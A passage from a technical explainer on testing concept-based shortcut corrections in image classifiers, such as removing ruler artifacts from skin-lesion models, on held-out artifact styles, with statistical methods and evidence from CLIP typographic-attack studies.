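Real styles overlap, so u₁ and u₂ won't be orthogonal. Two white plastic rulers, for example, have more in common than two objects chosen at random. Cosine similarity measures this overlap, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If the cosine similarity between u₁ and u₂ is 0.5, the share that survives for K = 1 falls from 70% to 35%. If the vectors point in partly opposite directions, as they might for a dark ruler and a bright one, the surviving share rises above 70%. Calculating the surviving share for real styles therefore requires measuring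 their overlap.

With a non-linear head, the remaining 70% of a shift can have almost any effect on the output. If the head reacts only when the ruler signal exceeds 80% of its usual strength, 70% is below the threshold and the correction also works on the new ruler. If the head reacts fully to anything above 20%, the new ruler keeps its entire effect.

If a ruler shifted every image's activations by the same vector in one layer, it would generally shift different images by different vectors in the next. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding a vector in one layer can have the same effect, for every image, as adding another vector in a later layer only if the layers in between are a linear map plus a function that repeats itself with exactly the first vector as its period. A trained network is very unlikely to meet this condition.

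Nicolson and colleagues also ran into the problem with rulers when they trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma on ISIC 2019. They fitted ruler directions at several layers, using photographs from a second skin-lesion collection. At one layer the TCAV score was above the level for random directions, which suggests that rulers push the prediction towards malignant, but at a later layer it was below that level, which suggests the reverse. The two directions' accuracies at recognising rulers differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one over the other. They drew no conclusion about whether this network uses rulers.

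Fine-tuning loosens the link further. RR-ClArC penalises the product of the gradient and h. For a linear head the gradient is just the weight vector w, so the penalty vanishes whenever w · h = 0, and many weight vectors satisfy that equation. Start again from the head that reads only m, with h fitted on one ruler:

- If fine-tuning makes the smallest change to w that satisfies the equation, the result is the same as projection, and a new ruler keeps an effect of 1.4.
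- If it removes the weight on m altogether, a new ruler has no effect.
- If it leaves the weight on m alone and adds a negative weight on u₁, the two cancel on the tested ruler, and a new ruler keeps its full effect of 2.0.

The penalty and the effect of the ruler that defined h are both zero in all three cases. The ordinary training loss and the fine-tuning images determine which solution the network reaches.

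### What a template brings of its own

Position is the best-documented part of u_t. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid that roughly follows the picture, with a list of numbers at each grid point. A CAV fitted on the full grid has the same layout. Nicolson and colleagues measured the length of the CAV's vector at each grid point to see which parts of the picture it was sensitive to. In *Elements*, a synthetic dataset of simple coloured and textured shapes, the CAV for "red" was about equally strong everywhere when the exemplars had red shapes anywhere in the picture. It was strong on the left and close to zero elsewhere when the red shapes appeared only on the left. They found a similar result with photographs of stripes after greying out either the middle or the edges.

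A correction based on such a direction would have little effect on a ruler on the other side of the image. Where h is close to zero, projecting it out subtracts almost nothing, and the RR-ClArC penalty puts almost no weight on the gradient. A test that always pastes the ruler into the same corner can't detect this.

A measure of success based on the same template would miss the same forms of the artifact that the correction misses. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left side of the picture. The direction for "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score for this class, while the direction for "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random directions. Whether the network appeared to use stripes therefore depended on which stripe direction was tested.

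Nicolson and colleagues' skin-lesion network shows that the examples can carry a position without anyone intending it. One artifact was "dark borders", meaning blacked-out rectangles in the picture, and its direction was concentrated at the top. The researchers suspected that the examples were lopsided, so they flipped them at random, horizontally and vertically, and fitted the direction again. The new direction identified dark borders more accurately, which supports their suspicion. To their surprise, it was still concentrated near the top, so flipping the examples doesn't guarantee an even direction.

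Some correction experiments remove position from h in another way. Dreyer and colleagues keep only each filter's highest activation over the whole grid before they fit the CAV, so the vector no longer records where the artifact was. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that directions came closer to the intended concept when the fitting method ignored position. This safeguard doesn't help with size, colour or shape, and a network can still respond more strongly to an artifact in one place than in another.

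The effect of colour depends on the background. Dreyer and colleagues found that adding a black timestamp to a dark photograph hardly changed the activations, and neither did brightening an already bright X-ray. The shift in these images had little similarity to h, although the drawing rule was the same as for all the others. A white timestamp would presumably stand out on dark photographs, but those photographs contribute little to a correction tuned on black timestamps.

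The size of an artifact can itself be the cue, as with the lead letter on the hand X-rays. If the experimenter pastes one letter at one size, both h and the test reflect only that size, and the network may still use the difference between small and large letters after the correction.

A person would probably describe the microscope circle that Pahde and colleagues drew as a black surround, but their networks responded to the curved edge between black and skin. A real microscope picture might have an edge that is blurred, wider or off-centre, and the same direction might then fail to cover it even though the black surround is shared. Testing on the drawn circle can't show whether this happens, because every test image has the same kind of edge.

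A pasted patch also has an outline. If the experimenter pasted the same cut-out into the training and test images, the outline is part of u_t in both, and a correction can score better by suppressing it. If the correction was instead built from natural rulers and tested on pasted ones, the outline makes it look worse than it is on real rulers. In *Reveal to Revise*, for example, h came from photographs of real rulers on skin, and only the test images had pasted ones. Any response to the cut edge is therefore outside h and remains after the correction. A shared template inflates the result only through features that are in both the images used to fit the correction and the test images.

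### Same concept, different pictures

The model assumes that two styles share a sizeable part m. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how similar directions for the same concept are when they come from different sets of pictures. They used a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They took 32 concepts that occur in two labelled photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and fitted one CAV per concept on each collection.

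Every direction then had to separate photographs with and without its concept in a held-out part of its own collection. This was measured by the AUC, the probability that a random photograph with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The AUC averaged 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept averaged only about 0.08. For "rock", the AUCs were 92.6% and 82.8%, and the similarity was −0.02. Among the five concepts listed, "ceiling" had the most similar pair, at 0.27.

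Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections cause this. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of the ADE20k photographs. The researchers conclude that explanations based on such directions hold only for images like the ones used to fit them.

We cannot put 0.08 into the formula and conclude that 92% of a shortcut survives, because two directions can be far apart due to noise as well as differences between the pictures. Each direction is a vector with hundreds of entries, so it can contain a lot of noise. CAVs from linear classifiers also pick up unrelated features more readily than pattern-based CAVs, so differences of means on the same two collections might have agreed better. The result does show that testing a direction on new photographs from its own source is a weak check, because the directions in all 32 pairs recognised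 their concept reasonably well and still mostly pointed in different directions.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues went further and fitted directions without any examples of the concept. They used a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. For "horse", they first trained a standard linear classifier on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses, collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one, and trained a second classifier with these mistakes in place of the horse pictures. On new pictures, half of which showed the object, the standard classifiers were right 81% of the time on average and those trained on the mistakes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

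So things that tend to appear with the object were enough to get most of the accuracy above chance. The two directions for each object were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often share a room, had a cosine of 0.44. Some of the 0.62 comes from the procedure, since the first classifier chose the pictures that trained the second one. The 74% is harder to attribute to the procedure, because Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured it on real examples of the object.

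They also found that the standard classifiers separated their 100 training pictures perfectly for all 148 objects. This is nearly always possible when a layer has far more activations than there are pictures. So the fact that a direction perfectly separates an experimenter's 50 ruler photographs from 50 clean ones is no evidence that it represents rulers.

The clean images influence the direction too. Nicolson and colleagues fitted directions for medical features of skin lesions, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The directions for these two should be opposed, or at least dissimilar. With images labelled "absent" as the comparison group, each was more similar to the other than to any other feature's direction, although the similarity was only 0.11. With random images as the comparison group, the pattern disappeared. They think the shared comparison group caused it, because both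 directions start from the same average and so contain whatever sets that group apart. In a ruler correction, if the clean photographs all came from one camera, the direction could also include the difference between cameras. Removing that difference would then improve the correction's score on a test set built from the same photographs.

### What the alignment scores measure

Dreyer and colleagues checked their directions against a known answer, the movement that an inserted artifact causes in the activations. The scores given earlier, over 90% for pattern-based CAVs and under 60% for classifier-based ones, are for the average movement over all images. They also compared h with the movement in each image and averaged those scores, which gave lower values for every method. Pattern-based CAVs still did best, often scoring about twice as high as the others. The per-image scores are lower because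 the same artifact moves the activations of different images in somewhat different directions, and averaging the movements first cancels much of that variation.

The check used the same artifact that had produced h, which almost guarantees a high score for a pattern-based CAV. Such a CAV is the difference between the average image with the artifact and the average image without it. If the images that received the artifact were a random part of their class, this difference equals, apart from chance, the average shift that the artifact causes in that class. The check compares the CAV with that same average shift, measured on pairs of images. A score over 90% confirms that there were enough examples and that the shift carries over to the images in the comparison. The check doesn't include a second font, colour or brightness.

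In the linear model, a direction fitted on one ruler aligns 100% with the shift from that ruler, 30% with the shift from any other ruler, and 55% with m, the part of the shift that all rulers share. Dreyer and colleagues' measurement corresponds to the 100% figure, but a claim about rulers in general depends on the other two.

The comparison between methods is still valid, because every method was tested against the same shift. Pahde and colleagues repeated this comparison in *Navigating Neural Space* at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, on three datasets with artificial concepts. The pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true shift at every layer, but the classifier-based ones were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Choosing a direction by how well it detects the artifact would therefore often give the wrong one for a correction.

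Better alignment also went with better corrections. When Dreyer and colleagues ran RR-ClArC on VGG-16 with each type of CAV, the pattern-based one gave the highest accuracy on the biased test set in all their experiments with inserted artifacts. But they used the same artifact to define the direction and compute the alignment score, and it also appeared on the test images. The result therefore supports only the claim that a direction closer to one template's effect is better at removing that effect.

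Measuring alignment on a second ruler would be more informative, but a low score there wouldn't prove that the correction fails. If h were exactly m, the ideal direction for a head that reads only m, the correction would completely remove the effect of every ruler. Each ruler would still add its own u_t to the shift, however, so the alignment with any one of them would be only 55%. The experimenter has to paste in a new ruler and look at the output to find out whether it still changes the prediction.

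## How is a test with held-out artifact styles run and read?

Pasting in one new ruler shows whether a correction works on that ruler. To find out how far the correction carries over to others, an experimenter needs rulers of several styles and has to keep some of them out of every step of the correction. The test then goes like this:

1. Sort the exemplars into styles, keeping all rulers from one maker together.
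2. Choose the styles that the correction may use and hold out the rest.
3. Paste a ruler of each style into the same clean test images and measure the paired gap for each style.
4. Correct the network and measure every gap again with the same images and the same pasted rulers.
5. Go back to the uncorrected network and repeat with different styles held out.

The paired gap for style s is the average change in the network's output when the experimenter adds a ruler of that style:

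g_s = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ with ruler s) − p(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of test images and p(x) is the predicted probability of melanoma. A gap of 0.30 means the ruler raises this probability by 30 percentage points on average. Accuracy on a biased test set can hide part of such a shift, because the higher probabilities make the network misclassify some harmless moles but also catch some melanomas it would have missed, and the two effects partly cancel.

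A style is held out if none of its images are used to compute the artifact direction h, make the masks, set the penalty weight λ or choose the layer. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which is about correcting a language model's errors, describes a similar precaution. Before correcting each case, the researchers removed it from the data used to select the 20 internal concepts most strongly associated with the outcome, so that the case did not influence which concepts were used to correct it.

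### A worked grid

The numbers in this grid are invented. Each row shows the gaps that remain after one correction, and the last column shows accuracy on clean images.

| Styles used for the correction | Gap on A | Gap on B | Gap on C | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before correction) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 84% |
| A | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 83% |
| B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 84% |
| C | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 83% |
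| The other two | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 83% (mean of three) |

The correction fitted on ruler A cuts the gap on A from 0.30 to 0.02, a reduction of 93%. A test that pastes in only ruler A would produce only this number. The reduction is 29% on B and 25% on C, an average of 27% on the held-out styles. Dividing 27% by 93% gives a transfer ratio of 0.29, so the correction is less than a third as effective on the new rulers as on ruler A.

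The linear model described earlier gives a similar transfer ratio, 0.30, for a correction fitted on one style.

The last row of the grid is the leave-one-style-out test. Each of its three gaps comes from a correction fitted on the other two styles, so the 0.17 for A comes from one fitted on B and C, and the 0.13 for B from one fitted on A and C. The average reduction is 45%. The single-style rows show how much a test on one shared template would exaggerate the reduction. The leave-one-style-out row is a better guide to what a clinic with an unfamiliar ruler can expect, because an experimenter with three styles would normally use all of them for the final correction. It is probably a little pessimistic, because each correction in the row was fitted on one style fewer than the final one would be. In the linear model, the reduction on a new style is 46% with two fitted styles and 56% with three.

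The two reductions should appear next to the transfer ratio. A correction that removes 10% of the gap on A and 9% on the others has a ratio of 0.9 but leaves nearly all of the shortcut in place.

### Three patterns to look for

Suppose three other corrections, all fitted on A, produce these results (also invented):

| Correction | Gap on A | Gap on B | Gap on C | Clean accuracy | Transfer ratio |
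|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 84% | |
| Generalises | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 83% | 0.94 |
| Suppresses only the template | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 84% | 0.03 |
| Damages the network | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 55% | 1.00 |

The damaged network has the best transfer ratio. A network that gives every picture a 30% chance of melanoma would have a gap of zero for every style of ruler, and only the accuracy column would show that it can't diagnose anything. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes this kind of damage to artifact directions that also contain other concepts.

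Clean accuracy does not detect one kind of false success. Suppose a correction halves every logit. A ruler that raised the logit by 2.0 now raises it by 1.0, so the gap in logits falls by 50% for every style and the transfer ratio is 1. Accuracy stays the same, because the 50% threshold lies at a logit of zero and halving a logit never changes its sign. But the ruler still pushes the same lesions over the threshold.

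Counting changed decisions shows when a correction has only shrunk the logits. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) measures the share of images whose predicted class changes when the same small marker is added. In a network that had learned a shortcut from the marker, the share was 33.5% over 9,000 test images. A correction that only halves the logits would leave that share unchanged.

### Other reasons why a gap can remain

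In the first grid, the correction fitted on A still leaves a gap of 0.17 on B. This gap could have several causes. The most obvious is that the correction is too specific to ruler A.

The rotation tests whether the method can correct for B at all, because it includes a correction fitted on B. That correction brings B's gap down to 0.03, so the method can handle B when it is fitted on B. If the gap had stayed at 0.16, the experimenter's choice of template would not explain the failure.

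A correction can also appear to fail on a style because the network never relied on that style. If B's gap is 0.02 both before and after the correction, the reduction is 0%, but there was hardly anything to remove. With gaps this small, noise can produce almost any percentage. The experimenter can set a minimum gap before correction in advance, say 0.10, and leave styles below it out of the transfer ratio. Their gaps still belong in the grid, because a correction can give a harmless ruler an effect it didn't have before, as happened in the linear model when the network relied on one particular ruler.

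Differences in visibility can also affect the result, since B may be paler or thinner than A and a network's response need not grow in proportion to an artifact's strength. In preliminary runs for *Stable but Wrong*, markers with strengths of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 raised the share of changed predictions by 12.7, 32.7 and 41.8 percentage points over a network without the shortcut. Going from 0.05 to 0.10 added 20 points, but going from 0.10 to 0.15 added only 9. The same correction could therefore produce different percentage reductions for a faint ruler and a bold one, even if it weakened both signals equally. To check for this, the experimenter can fade ruler A until its gap before correction matches B's, at 0.24. If correction then reduces the faded A's gap to 0.02 but B's only to 0.17, faintness doesn't explain the difference.

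Finally, any pasted object might move the output, because it covers skin or has a cut edge. Suppose B is a wide ruler, and a plain skin-coloured strip of the same shape, in the same place, raises the melanoma probability by 0.12 both before and after the correction. Subtracting the strip's effect leaves a ruler-specific gap that falls from 0.12 to 0.05. That is a reduction of 58%, twice the 29% in the grid. (The subtraction assumes that the effect of covering skin and the effect of the ruler add up, which is only roughly true in a network.)

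A network that never learned the shortcut gives another baseline. In *Stable but Wrong*, the marker changed 1.2% of such a network's predictions, compared with 33.5% for the network with the shortcut, so almost none of the effect came from the mere presence of a patch.

The 29% reduction on B also needs a control, since any fine-tuning might have shrunk the gap a little. *Stable but Wrong* compares further training on images chosen to contradict the shortcut with two controls of the same size: randomly chosen images, and matched images without the cue. The equivalent for a ruler correction is to run the whole procedure with a random direction in place of h, or with no penalty. If B's gap also falls to 0.17 in the control run, the correction has not transferred from A to B.

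### Why thousands of images can't replace a second style

A claim about rulers in general concerns the average gap over all the ruler styles that might appear, and each style in the test is one draw from that population. If all 5,000 lesions in a test set carry the same ruler, the test has 5,000 observations of lesions but only one of ruler styles.

The error of the estimated average therefore has two parts. With S styles, N test images in total and a different set of images for each style,

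variance = (between-style variance)/S + (image variance)/N

The between-style variance describes how much the true gap differs from one style to another. The image variance describes how much the effect of one ruler differs from lesion to lesion. The standard error is the square root of the sum. If the standard deviations are 0.10 between styles and 0.30 between images, the formula gives:

| Styles | Images in total | Standard error |
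|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 200 | 0.041 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.023 |

Testing eight styles on 200 images gives a more precise estimate than testing one style on a million. An experimenter who tests one ruler and considers only the variation among images would calculate a standard error of 0.30/√5,000, or about 0.004, which is too small by a factor of 24. They couldn't detect the mistake from their results, because a single style provides no information about how much styles vary.

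Pasting every style into the same images barely reduces precision. If 625 lesions are each tested with each of the eight rulers, the 5,000 results are no longer independent, but the standard error rises from 0.036 to at most 0.037. Using the same lesions also makes the styles easier to compare.

Psychologists met this problem when choosing words for experiments. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment Edmund Coleman proposed in 1964. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks a few nouns and verbs at random, tests many people and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results hold up when new participants are tested on the same words, because each list favours one side, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs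 in general.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A fixed effect stays the same whenever someone repeats the study, while a random effect depends on which members of a population were sampled. The two experimenters treated their participants as a sample but their words as the whole language. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that tests that allow for variation among participants or among words, but not both, can in extreme cases give false positives at least ten times as often as intended, so that a 5% rate becomes 50% or more.

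*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) discusses a case very similar to the single ruler. Several studies had tested whether jurors believe child witnesses less than adult ones by showing videos of one child and one adult (sometimes two) reading a script. The results contradicted each other. When Wells and two other colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, perceived credibility varied far more within age groups than between them, and a random eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a random adult. Wells and Windschitl argue that an experiment with one witness per group has an effective sample size of one, however many jurors take part.

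They also think the wording of a conclusion can hide the problem, and suggest naming the individual instead of the category. For a correction, that means writing "the network no longer reacts to the white 15-centimetre ruler from supplier A" instead of "the network no longer reacts to rulers". Picking an especially typical-looking ruler doesn't help much, because an object that looks like the ideal example of a category may not be close to its average.

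The number of styles would matter less if networks treated all rulers alike, but people are poor at judging which differences are trivial to a network. Ball and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to count how often a word occurred in a list of 20. It was right 48.2% of the time when the lists were made up of "mango" and "peach", and 29.6% of the time when they were made up of "airedale" and "aspidistra". Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the usual margin of error is about four points. Ball and colleagues point out that this margin is only a lower bound when the wording of the prompt or the choice of listed words can also change the result.

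More images can even increase false confidence. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging experiments in which people respond to pictures or words that vary moderately. Accounting for the variation between stimuli reduced the standardised effect by 17% on average with 16 people and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 people and 16 stimuli. Here, test images correspond to the people and styles to the stimuli.

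However, if a hospital owns three kinds of ruler and will never use another, an experimenter who tests all three has covered the whole population of styles, so the error has no between-style term.

### Putting an interval around the result

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommend mixed models, which estimate an average effect and how much it varies across people and stimuli. For a correction, the model has to let the size of the reduction differ between styles, as well as letting some rulers have larger gaps than others both before and after it. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, showed by simulation that models that allow only for differences in overall level can have extremely high false-positive rates.

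A bootstrap is easier to explain and makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. It estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing results. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes a version that suits a table of images and styles:

1. Make a table with one row per test image and one column per held-out style, and enter the change in output for each combination.
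2. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that one style may come up twice and another not at all.
3. Draw rows in the same way, independently of the columns.
4. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns cross. If an image came up three times and a style twice, their cell counts six times.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

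The experimenter can use the same draws to get an interval for the transfer ratio by recalculating the ratio for each draw. Drawing only the rows would repeat Clark's fallacy, because every new sample would contain the same rulers.

With very few held-out styles, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. Suppose the gaps are 0.17 for style B and 0.15 for style C, as in the first grid, and there are so many images that their noise is negligible. A bootstrap sample can contain B twice, C twice or one of each, so its average is always 0.17, 0.15 or 0.16, and the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.17. An interval based on Student's t distribution, which accounts for how poorly two values estimate a spread, runs from 0.03 to 0.29. It assumes that B and C are random draws from a bell-shaped population of styles, but it reflects the uncertainty from having only two styles much better. With one held-out style,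 every bootstrap sample contains that same style, so the interval includes no variation between styles.

Three styles allow only 10 different combinations, while eight allow 6,435. The mathematical guarantee for the method in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) applies as the number of groups grows, which for a ruler test means more styles as well as more images. A larger test set can't make up for too few styles in a significance test either. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), Judd, Westfall and Kenny calculated the chance of detecting a real, medium-sized effect with 8 or 32 stimuli and up to 4,096 participants. As they added participants, the chance rose and then levelled off, in some cases well short of certainty.

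The corrections in a leave-one-style-out test overlap in the styles they are fitted on. The correction tested on A and the one tested on B both used C, so an unusual ruler C can shift both results together. Resampling the finished table ignores this. A stricter bootstrap resamples the styles and then refits every correction. All copies of a style must stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise a ruler drawn twice could be used both to fit a correction and to test it.

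## What have tests on unseen artifact styles found?

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which researchers fitted a correction on some styles of ruler, band-aid or timestamp and tested it on others. The search covered the ClArC family, other methods that erase a concept from a network's activations, and methods that switch off features found by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into many separate features).

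Researchers have also tried to improve the artifact direction in ways that don't widen the range of artifact styles it covers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples from one class, so that the direction doesn't also pick up differences between classes. The method in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* fine-tunes a set of directions to make them mutually orthogonal, which made a timestamp correction on VGG-16 more effective and less damaging.

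The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from other ways of changing a trained network and from tests of uncorrected networks. Some of it suggests that a correction built on one artifact style can also work well on others.

### Editing with one texture and testing on two others

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, changed how a network handles an unfamiliar appearance, such as a car with wooden wheels. An exemplar is a pair of images, such as a photograph of a car and the same photograph with a wood texture on the wheels. Let k be the activations for the wooden wheel just before a chosen layer, and v the activations for the ordinary wheel just after it. They search for new weights W′ that bring the layer's output f(k; W′) close to v, so that later layers receive nearly the same activations as they would for an ordinary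 wheel.

Santurkar and colleagues allow only a rank-one change to the weights. For a linear layer, the edit then depends on the input only through a single dot product, as the projection step in P-ClArC does. When they lifted this restriction, the edit corrected far fewer errors. They think the restriction stops the edit from overfitting to the few exemplars.

Their large-scale test comes close to the held-out design. They used existing segmentation models to find roads, wheels, grass and similar things in photographs, and a style-transfer program to repaint them in eight styles, such as snow, wood and graffiti. Each style had three texture images. They picked one at random for the exemplars and held out the other two. They also chose the layer and the training settings using validation images with that same texture, so the held-out textures played no part in the edit.

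The measure of success was the share of errors corrected:

(errors before the edit − errors after it) / errors before the edit

Santurkar and colleagues counted only images that the network had classified correctly before repainting. With three exemplars from one class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, and the improvement extended to held-out textures. They show the results for seen and held-out textures in a bar chart without printing the values, so an exact transfer ratio isn't available.

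Ordinary fine-tuning on the same exemplars had more mixed results. It corrected errors in the class that supplied the exemplars, even with held-out textures, but in other classes it typically caused more errors than it fixed. A change can carry over to new styles and still fail on new classes. Testing new styles on images from only one class would not have revealed this difference between classes.

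The evidence for ruler corrections is limited in two ways. Two wood textures applied by the same program may be more alike than rulers from two makers. The network also had not learned to use wood as evidence for a class, so the edit helped it handle an unfamiliar surface and did not have to remove a learned cue.

A smaller experiment by Santurkar and colleagues does involve a cue. CLIP, a network OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with text. If someone sticks a note reading "iPod" on a household object, CLIP may classify the object as an iPod. Santurkar and colleagues edited a version of CLIP using one pair of images, a photograph of a can opener with the typed word "iPod" pasted on it and the same photograph with a white patch in place of the word. They then tested the edited network on smartphone photographs of six household objects, each with "iPod" handwritten on a piece of paper.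 The edit corrected all the errors.

So a correction built on typed letters worked on handwriting. But the test included only six objects, and a correction that works on 60% of such objects would have about a 5% chance of working on all six. The exemplar and the test also used the same word.

### From typed words to handwritten notes

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that CLIP confuses words with objects because text on products and signs often appears next to the thing it names. If so, CLIP learned a shortcut from its training images, as the skin-lesion classifier did with rulers. Typed text is easy to paste into photographs, and handwriting on paper is a clearly different style to test on.

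Materzyńska and colleagues trained a "forget to spell" linear projection that reduces CLIP's image vector from 512 numbers to 256. Training moved the vector for each photograph closer to the vector for a copy with a word rendered on it, and moved apart the vectors for pairs that shared only the written word. All the training text was computer-generated, and half of it was nonsense strings. For the test, they photographed 20 objects with one of eight misleading words attached, 180 images in all. The projection raised accuracy on these images from 49.4% to 77.2%.

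On ImageNet photographs with rendered text, the same projection raised accuracy from 33.0% to 40.6% and lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the gap between the two shrank from 23.7 to 9.8 points. The projection clearly carried over to handwritten notes, but these results don't show that it works better on handwriting than on the text it was trained on, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the photographed test has far fewer.

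In the more recent *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues worked with CLIP models that cut a picture into patches and use units called attention heads to gather information from the patches into one summary vector. They typed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the text. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched off each head's contribution to the summary vector and kept it off if accuracy improved on images with misleading typed labels. They stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by a full percentage point, or earlier if ten heads in a row didn't help. In the smallest of the five models, they left 8 of 144 heads switched off.

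The typed labels were set in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial. Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and then tested the models on other typed labels and on three collections of handwritten sticky notes. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Test images | Text | Accuracy before | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | typed | 52.3% | 20.1 |
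| Food-101 | typed | 55.4% | 24.8 |
| Aircraft | typed | 19.0% | 8.6 |
| RTA-100 (1,000 images) | handwritten | 55.0% | 13.5 |
| Materzyńska's photographs (180) | handwritten | 51.2% | 19.4 |
| PAINT (110) | handwritten | 54.4% | 17.8 |

The gains on handwriting ranged from about two thirds of the gain on ImageNet-100 to almost all of it. The change in writing style may not explain even the largest shortfall, because the gain also depends on the objects in the pictures. With typed text alone, it ranged from 8.6 points on aircraft to 24.8 on food.

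Hufe and colleagues also found that the correction made the models worse at reading. Accuracy on a benchmark of words cropped from photographs fell by about 9 to 30 points. The heads they removed therefore seem to process writing in general, like m, the part that all rulers share in the linear model. This probably explains why the correction transferred so well.

The three handwritten collections did not agree on which correction was best. Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token to place in front of the class names. They trained it on the same typed ImageNet-100 labels and ran both methods on one of the five models:

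| Handwritten test | Gain from Dyslexify | Gain from Defense-Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Materzyńska's photographs | 10.0 | 32.2 |
| PAINT | 14.6 | 10.0 |

Testing only on Materzyńska's photographs would have shown Defense-Prefix well ahead of Dyslexify, but Dyslexify did better on the other two collections. The collections differ in their objects and words as well as their handwriting, so the reversal can't be attributed to style alone.

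The test on skin lesions in *Dyslexify* used only typed text. Hufe and colleagues added misleading labels to ISIC 2019 photographs to choose the heads, then tested the correction by adding labels to photographs from other lesion collections. Accuracy on the labelled images rose from 62.1% to 81.4% in one collection and from 19.5% to 24.4% in another. The correction therefore carries over to new lesions, but the test doesn't show whether it would work on a handwritten label beside a mole.

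### A perfect detector that missed real text

Removing heads differs from removing an artifact direction, but Hufe and colleagues also ran a side experiment that is closer to fitting a CAV, with a less reassuring result. They trained a linear classifier to tell ImageNet-100 photographs with typed labels from the original photographs. It separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.0) but classified many originals that contained real text as having none. The attention of a single head gave a lower AUC, 0.887, but inspection of the pictures suggested that it also responded to watermarks and copyright tags.

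Hufe and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned superficial features of their typed labels. The task setup probably contributed, because photographs with real text belonged to the "original" group, and the classifier was counted as correct when it called them text-free. Training could therefore have taught it to ignore real text, or even to treat it as a sign that there was no typed label.

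A ruler direction would have the same problem if some photographs in the clean group contained rulers that nobody had labelled. Take the linear model with one fitted ruler, and suppose that 10% of the clean examples contain a second style. The direction becomes

h = 0.9m + u₁ − 0.1u₂

After projection, the second ruler keeps 81% of its effect, compared with 70% when the clean group has no rulers. The ruler used to fit the projection keeps only 8%, so a test on that ruler would still make the correction look successful.

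A direction that fails to detect real text might still work for correction, since the earlier comparisons of CAVs showed that the best direction for detecting an artifact can be a poor one for removing it. But perfect accuracy on a drawn artifact is weak evidence that a direction also covers natural ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they generated images to visualise their directions. A standard direction for "car" also appeared to respond to vegetation and stretches of road.

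### The same scene with typed and handwritten words

The test collections in *Dyslexify* show different objects, so they can't isolate the effect of the writing. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using three versions of each scene. Nine people used their own phones to photograph objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, producing 1,162 images with 206 different words. For the clean version, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note. For the typed version, they put the same word back in the Roboto font, in the colour of the original ink.

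Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 uncorrected CLIP-type models. Handwriting lowered accuracy by about 26 points on average, and typed text by about 36. They concluded that typed text is a reliable substitute for handwriting in such tests.

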